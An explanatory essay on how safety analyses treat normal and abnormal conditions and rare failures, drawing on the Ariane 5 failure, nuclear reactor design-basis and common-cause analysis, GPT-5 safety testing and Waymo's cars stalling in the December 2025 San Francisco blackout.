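# Normal and abnormal conditions in AI safety: how safety models treat rare failures

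## What normal and abnormal mean in a safety analysis

A safety analysis is a structured judgement of whether a system is safe enough to use. It relies on a safety model, which describes the system, its surroundings and the ways it might fail. No safety model covers everything, so the judgement holds only for a certain range of uses, inputs and surroundings, called normal conditions. An event is abnormal if it falls outside this range, or if it falls inside but the system doesn't work as its makers intended. These terms come largely from older branches of engineering, such as nuclear power and aviation. Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) have adopted much of this vocabulary, often for systems whose range of use nobody has written down.

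The European rocket Ariane 5 failed on its first flight because it reused software from Ariane 4 whose specification did not mention the new rocket's normal trajectory. On 4 June 1996, about 40 seconds after the flight sequence began, the rocket veered off course, broke up and exploded. The fault lay in its two inertial reference units, which measure the rocket's attitude and movement for the flight computer. Their software came almost unchanged from Ariane 4, where it had worked well. According to the Ariane 5 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996), engineers had searched that software for number conversions that could cause an error, and found seven variables at risk. They protected four and left the other three unprotected, partly to keep the computer's workload under a target of 80%, because they reasoned that physical limits or a wide margin would keep the values small.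 For one of the three, a value related to horizontal velocity, this was true on Ariane 4, but Ariane 5 gained horizontal speed much faster. The value exceeded its limit, and both units shut down almost simultaneously.

The project partners had agreed to leave the Ariane 5 trajectory out of the units' specification. The supplier tested the hardware against environmental stresses harsher than any expected on Ariane 5, but nobody ran the units through a simulated Ariane 5 flight. The Inquiry Board concluded that such a test would have exposed the fault.

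### Three senses of "normal"

In everyday speech, "normal" often means frequent or typical, which is the statistical sense. In the functional sense, a thing is normal when it works as designed. *Normality and the Turing Test* (Kabbach, 2025) traces the distinction to medicine and quotes King's 1945 remark that "the average may be, and very often is, abnormal."

A rare event can be functionally normal. The Ariane software that failed in 1996 was still running after lift-off because of a feature from earlier Ariane rockets. If a countdown stopped in its last seconds, the feature let crews restart it without repeating an alignment that took 45 minutes or more. Crews used the feature once, in 1989. Such a stop was very unusual, but the system handled it as its designers had planned.

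A malfunction can also be the most common outcome. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the safety document for the language model GPT-5, includes results on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. Without web access, the older model GPT-4o answered 44% of them correctly and 52% wrongly, and the reasoning version of GPT-5 still got 40% wrong. GPT-4o's false answers were malfunctions even though they outnumbered its correct ones, because OpenAI was training its models to avoid them.

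*Varieties of Risk* (Ebert, Smith and Durbach, 2020) uses another sense, in which an event is normal if it needs no special explanation. If the lights at home flicker and someone says this is not normal, they imply there is a cause to find, perhaps faulty wiring. A particular set of six lottery numbers is far less probable than a flicker, but it needs no such explanation, because some set has to come up. *Reverse-Engineering Risk* (O'Sullivan and Mace, 2024) stresses that this kind of normalcy depends on the evidence. Given evidence that the trains are reliable and a traveller left the office on time, a missed train would call for an explanation, even if the traveller did in fact miss it. By the same test, another wrong answer from GPT-4o needs no special explanation for anyone who knows its SimpleQA score.

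### Risk as probability and risk as normalcy

On the probabilistic account, which philosophers treat as standard, the risk of an event rises with its probability given the available evidence. Ebert and colleagues describe a second account, based on normalcy, which they call "normic". On this account, an event is a higher risk if it could happen in more normal circumstances.

Ebert and colleagues compare the probabilistic and normalcy accounts of risk using a thought experiment by the philosopher Duncan Pritchard. One hidden bomb will explode if six given numbers come up in a lottery, at odds of fourteen million to one. Another, which Pritchard stipulates has the same odds of exploding, will go off only if the weakest horse wins the Grand National by at least ten furlongs, the worst football team left in the FA Cup beats the best by ten goals, and the Queen spontaneously speaks a sentence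 of Polish in her next public speech. On the probabilistic account, the bombs are equally risky, but on the normalcy account the lottery bomb is riskier because nothing strange has to happen to set it off. When Ebert and colleagues asked 105 people about the two bombs, most judged the risks equal, and about a third judged the lottery bomb riskier.

The accounts also disagree about what Ebert and colleagues call checklist reasoning, which infers that the overall risk of something going wrong is low because each way it could go wrong carries a low risk. The inference is valid on the normalcy account, where the risk of "A or B" equals the larger of the two separate risks, but invalid on the probabilistic account. For example, if a hundred independent failures each have a one in a thousand chance of occurring, the chance that at least one occurs is almost 10%. Regulators of health and environmental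 risks use something close to checklist reasoning in de minimis risk management, where they disregard every risk below a fixed threshold.

The normalcy account also has an awkward consequence. If the lottery bomb needs numbers with odds of a billion to one, its risk on this account is unchanged, since those numbers would need no explanation either. Ebert and colleagues therefore defend a pluralism in which both notions of risk are legitimate. Probability is the notion to use for estimating how much harm a widely used system will do, because harm adds up with the number of occurrences, however little explanation each one needs. Normalcy is better suited to identifying which events should prompt a search for a cause.

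### The steps of a safety analysis

The essay *What Do We Actually Mean by AI Safety?* uses the example of a charity that deploys an AI agent to read donor records, answer staff questions and send emails. The charity instructs the agent never to disclose confidential donor information. A safety analysis of the agent would go roughly as follows.

The analyst first sets the scope of the analysis by specifying the system version, users, inputs and surroundings it covers. Nuclear engineers do this with a design basis, the set of accidents that a plant must withstand, and makers of driverless cars do it with an operational design domain, the roads, weather and speeds in which the car may drive itself. Valiaveedu (2026), in *Operability and Functionality within Advanced Cyber Systems*, uses the more general term "operational profile" for the conditions, inputs and performance expectations that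 characterise normal and abnormal operation. Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, argues that general-purpose AI models have no such defined boundary and that the number of possible applications makes their risk intractable to evaluate. Khlaaf proposes assessing each intended use separately, much as aviation authorities certify particular aircraft designs rather than aircraft in general. The choice of scope can exclude an event from the analysis. For example, a scope of "questions from staff" leaves out a request from an outsider who has stolen a staff member's password.

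The next step is to list hazards, which are states of the system that can lead to harm. Any event left off this list is also left out of the rest of the analysis. For the charity, one hazard would be an outgoing email that contains a donor's address and is about to go to the wrong person. Khlaaf insists that hazards also arise when a system meets its specification, so listing only malfunctions is not enough. On Ariane 5, for example, the specification required the reference units to stop their processors after any software error, and they did.

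The analyst then estimates how likely each hazard is to cause harm and how severe the harm would be. Khlaaf's framework multiplies the two estimates to get a single index. An event drops out of the analysis if its estimated probability is zero, or if the estimate comes from tests in which it never occurred. Other events remain in the analysis without a usable estimate. In the GPT-5 system card, OpenAI described emotional dependency and mental distress among users as particularly hard to measure, partly because they mattered a great deal but seemed uncommon.

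The analyst then compares each risk with an acceptance criterion, such as no more than one disclosure per million emails. Khlaaf considers this a weak point for AI because engineers cannot yet quantify the failures of machine-learning models as they can those of control equipment, which makes a tolerable level hard to set. A risk below the threshold requires no further measures, so it stays in the document but designers no longer address it. Many such risks may together exceed the threshold that each one met individually.

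The last step is to state the residual risk, the risk that remains after all planned safety measures are in place. This figure excludes anything left out at an earlier step. People can also omit the conditions when they repeat the statement. *What Do We Actually Mean by AI Safety?* lists four claims someone might make after 10,000 tests without a leak: that no leak occurred in those tests, that the model passed the evaluation, that the system will not leak in use, and that it cannot leak. The tests establish the first claim. The third needs a further argument that use will resemble the tests, and the fourth needs something like a permission system that blocks the agent's access.

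### Distribution shift

A distribution shift is a difference between the inputs developers used to train or test a system and the inputs it receives in use. *Planning for Mistakes*, a textbook chapter on software that contains machine-learned models, gives the example of a driverless train whose vision model detects adults on the track but misses children and unicyclists, because the training images included neither. *Open Problems in Robotic Anomaly Detection* (Gupta, Kurtz and colleagues, 2018) states more generally that a function F defining normal behaviour is valid only under a set of assumptions A, and that the monitoring systems of the time looked for departures from F without checking A. If a robot meant for flat floors moved onto a slope, its monitor would have no direct way to detect that the assumption of a flat floor no longer held.

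OpenAI acknowledged the shift in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), writing that ChatGPT's safeguards worked more reliably in short, common exchanges and that parts of the safety training could degrade as a conversation grew. The chatbot might correctly point to a suicide hotline when a user first mentioned suicidal intent, but many messages later give an answer that violated the safeguards.

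It is disputed how much of this the earlier tests missed. The parents of a teenager who died by suicide sued the company that month. Their complaint, as quoted in Tech Policy Press' *Breaking Down the Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide*, alleges that OpenAI had evaluated GPT-4o almost entirely on isolated prompts. PPC Land's *Parents sue OpenAI over teen's ChatGPT-assisted death* gives the figures behind the allegation, with 100% success on self-harm in single-prompt tests and 73.5% in multi-turn dialogues. The gap can't be attributed to length alone, because OpenAI deliberately made the dialogue set harder so that it would still give a useful signal on models that scored almost perfectly on the old set.

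OpenAI has since widened the range it tests. The *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* includes new tests on mental health, on which the August 2025 version of GPT-5 scored 0.273 and the October version 0.926. OpenAI warns that error rates on these tests do not represent average traffic. Before a launch in 2026, it added simulated extended conversations about self-harm, mental health and emotional reliance. *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) reports that safe responses in long conversations improved by 50% for suicide and self-harm cases, but it gives no baseline, so readers cannot tell how often the model still fails.

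### Random and systematic failures

A train axle breaks because it wears out. Engineers can estimate how often that happens from records of similar axles, and one axle's failure has little to do with another's. Such failures are random. Software does not wear out, but if it contains a design error, it fails every time an input triggers that error. Khlaaf cites a car-industry standard on these systematic failures, which says that only a change to the design or a similar factor can remove their cause.

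The distinction determines how much a backup helps. If wear stops each of two units once in a thousand flights, independently, both will fail on the same flight once in a million flights. But if a design error stops one unit, it also stops an identical unit with the same input, so the backup doesn't help. The Ariane 5 Inquiry Board found that the Ariane programme had planned for random hardware faults, so its rules switched off two units with working hardware in response to a software error.

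The mistakes of machine-learned models are also mostly systematic. *Planning for Mistakes* describes an obstacle detector with an average accuracy of 99.99% that consistently fails to detect wheelchair users. A detector would have that average if one image in 10,000 showed a wheelchair user and it missed all of them but made no other mistakes. The risk to most passengers is close to nil, but the detector never protects people in wheelchairs. Adding a second model may not help much, since models trained on the same data tend to make similar mistakes.

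Language models usually pick each word partly at random, so the same prompt may produce a harmful answer on one try and a harmless one on the next. The weakness behind the harmful answer is still systematic, because it is part of the trained model and recurs with similar prompts.

### How much a clean test run can establish

If a system fails with probability p on each use, the probability of seeing no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)^n. When no failures occur, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p that makes this probability 0.05. That value is very close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. If the true failure rate were higher than this bound, n trials without a failure would happen less than one time in twenty.

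After 1,000 tests without a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is 0.3%. A system used a million times a day could therefore fail 3,000 times a day and still have a reasonable chance of passing all 1,000 tests.

| Clean tests | 95% upper bound on failure rate | Failures a day at a million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3 in 1,000 | 3,000 |
| 10,000 | 3 in 10,000 | 300 |
| 100,000 | 3 in 100,000 | 30 |
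| 3,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 |

The bound assumes that the trials are independent and that the test inputs come from the same distribution as the inputs in use. Systematic failures make the first assumption doubtful, because testing a thousand near-copies of one question is much closer to running one trial than to running a thousand. A distribution shift violates the second assumption.

A tail event is a low-probability event at the far end of a distribution. Even a remote one becomes likely over enough uses. If each use independently has probability p of failure, the probability of at least one failure in N uses is 1 − (1 − p)^N. A one-in-a-million failure therefore has about a 63% chance of occurring at least once in a million uses, and more than a 99.99% chance in ten million. A suite of 1,000 tests would have about a one-in-a-thousand chance of catching it.

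## Nuclear reactors: accidents inside and outside the design basis

Serious reactor accidents are too rare for engineers to measure their frequency by waiting for them. Showing from accident-free operation alone that a reactor damages its core less than once in a million years would take about three million reactor-years. The 103 commercial reactors operating in the US in 2005 would need about 29,000 years to accumulate that much operating time. Nuclear engineers instead list the events that could start an accident, sort them by expected frequency, and use the failure rates of the parts involved to calculate how often the rarest accidents should happen.

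### Plant states and their frequencies

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) publishes safety standards for reactors. Its guide *Deterministic Safety Analysis for Nuclear Power Plants* sorts the possible conditions of a plant into categories called plant states. Normal operation is operation within specified limits and conditions, including startup, shutdown and refuelling. Anticipated operational occurrences are faults that designers expect during a plant's life. Design basis accidents are rarer, but the plant must still withstand them. Design extension conditions are accidents that are more severe than design basis accidents or involve additional failures.

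| Plant state | Indicative frequency per year | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Normal operation | No band | Full power, refuelling |
| Anticipated operational occurrence | More than 1 in 100 | Turbine trip, loss of grid power |
| Design basis accident | 1 in 100 to 1 in a million | Broken steam line, seized coolant pump |
| Design extension condition | No band | Loss of grid and backup power, core melt |

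Some countries use these frequencies for new reactors. Radiation dose limits are strictest for the most frequent states, so the limit is lower for a turbine trip than for a broken steam line.

The design basis therefore extends well past normal operation. The safety model includes abnormal events such as a broken steam line, and engineers have to show that the plant can cope with them. They make deliberately pessimistic assumptions, including that a safety component fails at the same time. To keep the work manageable, they group similar events and analyse the worst case in each group.

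All of this depends on the list of events that can start an accident. The IAEA asks for a list covering "all credible failures", but notes that analysts usually leave out starting events of very low frequency. They may also leave out operating modes that last a negligibly short time, if they can show that these modes add negligible risk.

Whether an event falls within the design basis depends on more than its frequency. In a station blackout, a plant loses both grid power and its own backup supply of alternating current. The average frequency, based on US data from around 2000, was about 5 per 100,000 reactor-years, which is within the range for design basis accidents. The IAEA nevertheless lists station blackout as a design extension condition, because it requires several safety components to fail together. A plant with two backup generators, either of which is enough, passes an analysis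 that assumes one failure, but that analysis does not estimate how often both will fail.

### From a lost grid connection to a core damage frequency

Probabilistic risk assessment estimates the frequency of such combinations. Its main result is often the core damage frequency, the expected number of accidents per reactor-year that damage the core. *Reevaluation of Station Blackout Risk at Nuclear Power Plants*, published by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission in 2005, gives the core damage frequency from blackouts for all 103 US reactors.

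The calculation starts with an event tree, a diagram that begins with one event and branches at each point where a safety measure may work or fail. Here that event is the loss of grid power. The NRC counted 24 such losses in 724 years of reactor operation between 1997 and 2004, or 0.036 losses per reactor-year after a small statistical adjustment.

At the next branch, the control rods either drop into the core and stop the chain reaction or fail to drop. If they drop, the fuel still gives off heat, so pumps must keep water flowing over it. The tree then branches on whether the emergency power system starts, which would let the electric pumps run. If it doesn't start, the plant is in a station blackout.

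To find the probability of that failure, analysts use a fault tree, which works backwards from a failure to its possible causes. For a plant with two diesel generators, the top of the tree is "no emergency power". Below it is an AND gate, because both generators must fail. Below each generator is an OR gate, because any one of several faults is enough to stop it. The NRC's average rates give these probabilities for a 24-hour run:

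| Fault | Probability |
|---|---|
| Generator does not start | 0.005 |
| Generator fails in the first hour | 0.0025 |
| Generator fails in the next 23 hours | 0.018 |
| Generator is out of service for maintenance | 0.009 |
| Any of these | 0.035 |

Small probabilities roughly add at an OR gate, while the probabilities of independent failures multiply at an AND gate. If the two generators fail independently, the probability that both fail is 0.035 × 0.035, or about 0.0012. The NRC's figure for a simple system of this kind is higher, about 0.002, mainly because some failures share a cause. The average across all US plants, some of which have three or four generators, is 0.0015.

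A blackout does not always damage the core. Many plants have a steam-driven pump that can keep cooling the reactor without alternating current, although it often needs batteries for its controls. The event tree branches again on whether this pump works, whether cooling water leaks out through valves or seals, and whether power returns in time. Suppose the batteries last four hours. The NRC's curves give a 16% chance that the grid is still unavailable when they run out and a 48% chance that nobody has repaired either of two failed generators. If these two events are independent, the chance that neither source is back is about 8%. Averaged over all plants and branches, these last defences fail in 5.5% of blackouts.

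The core damage frequency from blackouts is the product of the three figures:

0.036 × 0.0015 × 0.055 ≈ 0.000003 per reactor-year

That is three per million reactor-years, or about one every 3,200 years across the 103 reactors. Blackouts made up 18% of the total core damage frequency in the NRC's models.

The calculation also shows which parts matter most. When the NRC doubled the assumed failure rates of the diesel generators, the blackout estimate almost tripled, because the chance of two independent failures grows with the square of the failure rate.

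Such results had already changed US regulation. In some earlier risk analyses, blackouts accounted for more than 70% of a plant's risk, although plants had traditionally not been required to withstand them. In 1988 the NRC issued a rule requiring every plant to keep its core cool through a blackout of a specified length, which depended on the plant's generators and grid connection. According to *Dark and Dangerous*, a post by the US advocacy group Union of Concerned Scientists, the industry had opposed the rule, arguing that the grid and the backup supply were extremely unlikely to fail together. Both failed at the Vogtle plant in Georgia on 20 March 1990.

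### Common-cause failure

A common-cause failure is the failure of several parts from a single cause, such as the same maintenance mistake made on each. Suppose a plant has two pumps, either of which can cool the reactor alone, and each fails one time in 1,000. If the failures are independent, both pumps fail together one time in a million.

Now suppose that 5% of each pump's failures come from a cause that also stops the other pump. The probability of such a shared failure is 0.05 × 0.001, or 50 in a million. The remaining failures are still independent, and the chance that they stop both pumps adds just under one in a million. The joint probability is about 51 in a million, some fifty times the first estimate, although each pump is as reliable as before.

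In general, if each part fails with probability p and a share β of its failures also stops the other part, the probability of a joint failure is

βp + ((1 − β)p)²

When p is small, the first term dominates, and the independent estimate is too low by a factor of roughly β/p. This factor grows as the parts become more reliable. If each pump failed only once in 100,000 occasions and β stayed at 5%, the estimate would be too low by a factor of about 5,000.

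With the less reliable diesel generators, the effect is smaller. The NRC found that about 2.1% of failures to start and 2.8% of failures to run affected both generators in a pair. Applying these shares to the 24-hour probabilities adds about 0.0007 to the estimate of 0.0012 that assumes independent failures, which accounts for nearly all of the difference from the NRC's 0.002. A third generator helps, but less than it would if failures were independent, because 0.5% to 0.7% of failures in groups of three stopped all three.

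Analysts have to work out these shares from cases in plant records, because they can't derive them from a generator's design. The NRC's *CCF Parameter Estimates* describes searching reports of plant events and equipment failures for these cases. The 2020 update used the most recent 15 years of data.

Whole reactors can also fail together. On 14 August 2003, a single blackout cut grid power to nine US nuclear plants. *Analysis of Loss-of-Offsite-Power Events 2023 Update* (Johnson and Ma, 2024) reports an average of 0.024 grid losses per reactor-year for 2009 to 2023, a third lower than the NRC's earlier figure. But 13 of the 43 losses in that period came from six incidents that each affected more than one reactor at a site. The per-reactor average doesn't show this clustering, which matters if the reactors share staff or equipment.

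### Fukushima Daiichi

The NRC's 2005 study covered storms and other outside events that had cut grid power in the past. It otherwise excluded earthquakes, fires and floods, because the NRC did not yet have suitable models of them for all the plants. The study could therefore include a hurricane that brought down power lines, but not a flood that also disabled the generators. Its 90% uncertainty range for core damage from a blackout was already wide, from about 1 in 100 million to 1 in 100,000 per reactor-year. That range reflected differences between plants and uncertain failure rates, but not causes missing from the model.

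On 11 March 2011, an earthquake and tsunami struck the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan. The government's Investigation Committee on the Accident at Fukushima Nuclear Power Stations put the earthquake's magnitude at 9.0. The tsunami was larger than the plant was designed to withstand. The plant lost grid power and then its backup generators, and reactor cores melted. Multiplying the probability of losing the grid by the probability of losing the generators would have greatly underestimated the chance of losing both, because the same natural disaster caused both failures. Extra generators would have helped only if the water could not reach them or the equipment they relied on.

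Blackout was a known danger for reactors of this type. The Union of Concerned Scientists points out that it made up 58% of the estimated core damage risk at Oyster Creek and Millstone Unit 1, two US reactors very similar in design to Fukushima's Unit 1.

The plant's owner, Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), claimed that nobody could have foreseen the earthquake and tsunami. The NAIIC, an inquiry set up by Japan's parliament, rejected this claim. As quoted in Common Dreams' *Fukushima Nuclear Disaster 'Clearly Man-Made', says Parliamentary Panel* (2012), the inquiry found that regulators and TEPCO's management had several opportunities to take measures but "deliberately postponed" decisions. It concluded that the accident was "clearly 'man-made'". On this account, the plant lacked defences against the hazard because people put off acting on it, and a better calculation alone would not have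 fixed that.

### What regulators added beyond the design basis

After the accident, the IAEA revised its standard for reactor design. *Evaluation of Design Robustness of Nuclear Installations Against External Hazards* (2024), a summary of an IAEA publication by the engineering firm SGH, lists among the lessons that plants need margins against natural hazards larger than those in the design basis. It also warns of cliff-edge effects, where a slightly larger hazard causes a much worse outcome. For example, a slightly higher flood can reach a generator that would otherwise have kept running, and stop it.

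The revised standard requires designers to identify design extension conditions and plan practicable ways to prevent such accidents or limit their consequences. The IAEA's guide suggests a starting list that includes station blackout, loss of cooling for spent fuel, and loss of access to the sea or river that carries away the plant's heat. To find more, analysts assume that each safety system in turn fails completely, and work out what would happen after each of the more frequent faults. This method covers common-cause failures without requiring analysts to identify the cause.

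Under the guide, analysts should also consider whether a hazard could affect every reactor on a site at once. They may count on equipment only if it is qualified for that hazard or protected from it. For example, they can't count a generator as a backup in a flood if the water could disable it.

The guide goes further for core melt, which designers are to assume will happen whatever they have done to prevent it. A low estimated frequency does not justify leaving the containment, the structure that holds in radioactive material, unprotected against a melt. This guards against errors in the core damage frequency, since the containment must work even if the analysts have overlooked the cause of the accident.

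Designers must "practically eliminate" accidents that would cause a large or early release of radioactive material, by showing that the conditions for them are physically impossible or, with high confidence, extremely unlikely. Once they have shown this, they do not have to analyse the consequences. Showing that an accident is extremely unlikely again relies on a judgement about probability, which can be wrong for the same reasons as any other estimate of a rare event. Charles Perrow's normal accident theory gives a more general reason for doubt, because it holds that some accidents are unavoidable in complex and tightly coupled systems.

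### What an AI system can supply

Fault trees need components whose functions and failures engineers can list. An AI agent has some of these, such as the permission system that controls which records it can open, or a filter on outgoing email. But the language model at its centre consists of billions of numbers set by training, and engineers cannot identify a part that keeps donors' addresses private and look up how often it fails. An analyst can still put the model into a fault tree, as some risk models of frontier AI do, but usually only as a single box.

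The method also needs failure data, which AI developers can collect in far larger amounts than reactor operators can. The NRC had data on about 24,000 generator starts from five years, while a developer can run that many prompts through a model in a day. But nearly all the generator starts were tests. The NRC found only 162 occasions in seven years when a loss of voltage unexpectedly required a generator. The failure probability estimated from these was 3.5% for an eight-hour run, compared with 2.2% from the main dataset, though with so few failures the difference could be chance. A generator does much the same job in a test as in an emergency, but a language model's users may write things that its testers never tried.

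Finally, the design has to stay stable long enough for old records to apply. The NRC could pool five years of data because the generators changed slowly. GPT-5's scores on OpenAI's mental health tests more than tripled between the August and October 2025 versions, so a failure rate measured in August would have been out of date two months later. A developer can freeze a version, but all its copies will then be identical, which makes common-cause failure more likely. Suppose one copy of a model checks the work of another, each fails on 1 task in 1,000, and 90% of the failures are shared. Both copies then fail on about 9 tasks in 10,000, so the checker catches only one failure in ten.

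## Driverless cars in the San Francisco blackout of December 2025

Waymo, a driverless taxi company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet, had programmed its cars to treat a junction with dead traffic lights as a four-way stop, where vehicles take turns to cross. On 20 December 2025, a power cut put out traffic lights across much of San Francisco. Waymo's cars crossed thousands of dark junctions correctly, but many also stopped in the road and waited, some in the way of fire engines, although nothing in the cars seems to have broken.

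### The operational design domain

The engineering standard SAE J3016 defines a vehicle's operational design domain as the conditions in which it may drive itself, including weather, location, time of day and features of the road or traffic. A domain might be "streets and freeways in this mapped area, day or night, except in snow". It mostly describes the ordinary surroundings of one car, whereas a reactor's design basis lists accidents.

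In California, a manufacturer applying to the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) for a permit must state this domain. The California Public Utilities Commission's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026) describes how Waymo's domain grew. In 2022, the domain covered San Francisco and parts of neighbouring San Mateo County. The DMV approved larger areas in January 2024, March 2025 and November 2025. Waymo needed each approval before it could start driverless service in the added area.

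SAE J3016 also grades automation by how much a human still has to do. At level 4, which Waymo claims for its cars, the system must drive without human help while it stays in its domain. If it can't finish a trip, it must bring the car to a "minimal risk condition", a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash. The standard gives little guidance on where the car may stop. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the law professor Bryant Walker Smith argues for a minimum requirement. He thinks that if a car waiting for remote help simply pauses in a live traffic lane when a human driver wouldn't, it arguably belongs at level 3, where a person has to be ready to step in.

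### Harm without a malfunction

ISO 26262, a long-standing standard for car makers, covers malfunctions such as broken sensors and software bugs. But an automated car can hurt someone even when every part works as specified. ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers this kind of harm. It applies when the specification leaves something out, or when a component such as a camera or vision model performs too poorly for the situation.

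A triggering condition is the feature of a situation that exposes such a weakness. For example, low sun may dazzle a fault-free camera, so that the car fails to detect a pedestrian and doesn't brake. The low sun is the triggering condition, the camera's limited brightness range is the weakness, and the failure to brake is the hazardous behaviour.

The standard sorts driving scenarios into four groups, by whether the developer knows of them and whether they lead to hazardous behaviour:

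| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | The car handles low sun, and tests confirm it | Tests show that low sun hides pedestrians |
| Unknown | Nobody has considered a parade of unicyclists, but the car would stop for it | Nobody has considered a mirrored lorry, and the car would drive into it |

Developers try to shrink both hazardous groups. If they know a scenario is hazardous, they can improve the car or narrow its domain so that it no longer drives in those conditions, and then test whether the remaining risk is acceptable. They have to discover unknown scenarios first, through analysis, simulation and long periods of driving on public roads.

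Some hazardous scenarios will always remain unknown. Under ISO 21448, the developer handles this residual risk statistically. The developer decides how often hazardous behaviour would be tolerable, derives a target such as a number of miles to drive without it, and drives or simulates those miles. If the car meets the target, the developer can argue that the unknown scenarios are rare enough to accept. Monitoring continues after release because new scenarios will turn up in use.

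A target in miles suits hazards that each car encounters separately. To support a limit of one hazardous event per million miles with 95% confidence, a fleet needs to drive about three million miles without such an event. If 1,000 cars each drive 100 miles a day, they will finish in 30 days. But suppose the city has a major blackout once in ten years. The chance of one falling in those 30 days is under 1%, so the fleet would almost certainly meet its target without experiencing a blackout. Adding cars lowers that chance further, because it depends on how many days the fleet spends in the city, and a larger fleet finishes sooner.

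### What happened on 20 December

The utility Pacific Gas and Electric began to lose power at 1:09 pm, after a fire at a substation. According to the trade publication Smart Cities Dive, the outage peaked two hours later at about 130,000 customers, nearly a third of the city.

Waymo had about 1,000 cars in San Francisco, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies*. When a car's software has low confidence about how to proceed, the car contacts a remote operator, who advises on the safest action but doesn't steer. The car then normally drives on.

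Waymo explained in *Autonomously navigating the real world*, a statement from 23 December, that its cars may occasionally ask for confirmation before crossing a junction where the traffic lights are out. The cars crossed more than 7,000 such junctions on the day of the blackout, but the outage caused "a concentrated spike" in requests. A backlog formed, and cars waited in the road for answers.

The problem grew over several hours. Waymo's representatives said at a city hearing in March 2026, covered by The Voice of San Francisco, that its cars at first treated dark junctions as four-way stops and continued their trips. By evening the cars had encountered many more dark junctions, and their requests increasingly overloaded the remote operators.

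City officials at the hearing cited Waymo data showing nearly 1,600 stops of at least two minutes, or roughly one for every four or five dark signals crossed (Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*). The ratio is only a rough guide, because one car could stop several times and some may have been stuck behind other traffic. The committee also watched video of fire engines and buses behind stationary Waymos. In January, a Waymo representative had told the state regulator that stalled cars obstructed emergency vehicles in a "small number of instances" (Axios, 2026, *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline*).

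Delays on the hotline for reporting stuck cars slowed the emergency crews trying to clear them. Dispatchers called it 31 times, and one caller waited 53 minutes on hold, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*. According to the San Francisco County Transportation Authority, Waymo said the surge in requests from the cars had delayed answers on the hotline as well as stranding the cars.

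Mayor Daniel Lurie called Waymo's chief executive and asked for the cars to be taken off the streets. Waymo suspended service on Saturday evening, told its cars to pull over and park, and brought them back to their depots in waves. Tow-truck operators spent hours removing cars before service resumed on Sunday afternoon.

Outside experts first suspected the mobile phone network, which also failed in places, because a car without a connection can't get an answer from an operator. Smith listed two other possibilities, that the cars had rejected the operators' advice or that Waymo had no good way to manage more requests than its staff could handle. Waymo's later statement supports the last explanation but doesn't rule out that lost connections made some delays worse.

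### How one safe habit became a traffic jam

Waymo's safety model covered a single dark traffic signal. The car had a rule for it, and an operator could settle any unclear case. Thousands of dark signals at once were a different event because all the cars relied on the same group of operators.

An invented example shows how sharp the change can be. Suppose a fleet has 1,000 cars and 20 operators, and each request takes an operator one minute. On an ordinary day, each car asks for help about once every 100 minutes, so the operators receive ten requests a minute, half of what they can handle. If requests arrive independently, then by the standard queueing formula about one in 270 has to wait, and those that do wait six seconds on average.

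On the same assumption, 50 requests would arrive in one minute about once in ten trillion years. But if a blackout makes every car send a request once every 20 minutes, 50 requests arrive in the first minute, and the operators answer 20. The queue grows until 600 cars have stopped and the rest send only 20 requests a minute. Each stopped car then waits 29 minutes for an answer.

| Operators | Each moving car asks every | Cars stopped | Wait for an operator |
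|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 100 minutes | About 10 | Almost none |
| 20 | 20 minutes | 600 | 29 minutes |
| 40 | 20 minutes | 200 | 4 minutes |
| 20 | 40 minutes | 200 | 9 minutes |
| 20 | 60 minutes | Fewer than 20 | A few seconds |

In this example, the need for operators rose fivefold, and the number of stopped cars rose sixtyfold. The calculation also leaves out the traffic jam. Smith noticed in images from the blackout that some robotaxis were blocking others, so an operator might have to free one car before advice to the next could help. Answering requests in the order they arrived could therefore waste much of the operators' time.

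This is a common-cause failure, like the failure of a reactor's backup generators. The operators are a good backup as long as cars need them at different times, but the power cut made the cars all need help at once.

Waymo's statement doesn't give the number of operators or the assumptions behind that number, so it isn't certain that anyone treated the requests as independent. The company's disclosures fit that explanation, though. It had introduced the checks during its early deployment, "out of an abundance of caution", and was now "refining them to match our current scale". The checks had worked in smaller outages. In the invented example, a fleet of 200 cars could get through the same blackout without trouble because it would send only ten requests a minute. A test with that fleet would have passed, but the result would have been misleading for a fleet five times larger.

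Each car's decision was also reasonable on its own. Waiting a few seconds for confirmation makes a collision less likely, and a stationary car rarely hits anything, so stopping counts as the safe outcome in an analysis of one car at a time. But hundreds of stopped cars can block a fire engine, and that harm would not appear in Waymo's crash statistics.

Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who specialises in automated vehicle safety, said in Fortune (2025) that the cars' software did not appear to have failed and that the problem was an "operational management failure". On this view, the safety model has to include the operators, the hotline and the tow trucks as well as the car.

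Waymo's remedy was a software update that gives its cars information about regional power outages, so that they can cross dark junctions "more decisively". In the table, this corresponds to moving from a request every 20 minutes to one every 60. The update should work better than hiring, since doubling the number of operators still leaves 200 cars in the road. But reducing the checks carries a risk, because Waymo added them to catch mistakes at dark junctions. With fewer checks, the cars depend more on their own software, which is much the same in all of them.

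### Extraordinary or foreseeable

Waymo called the outage "a unique challenge for autonomous technology" and cited the city's advice to stay at home as evidence that the weekend was extraordinary. This argument has some merit, since dark traffic signals also caused gridlock among human drivers, police had to direct traffic by hand, and parts of the city's rail network stopped running.

Missy Cummings, a former safety adviser at the US road safety regulator, denied that this was an unusual case. "California loses power all the time," she told Axios. Koopman called the failure "entirely foreseeable".

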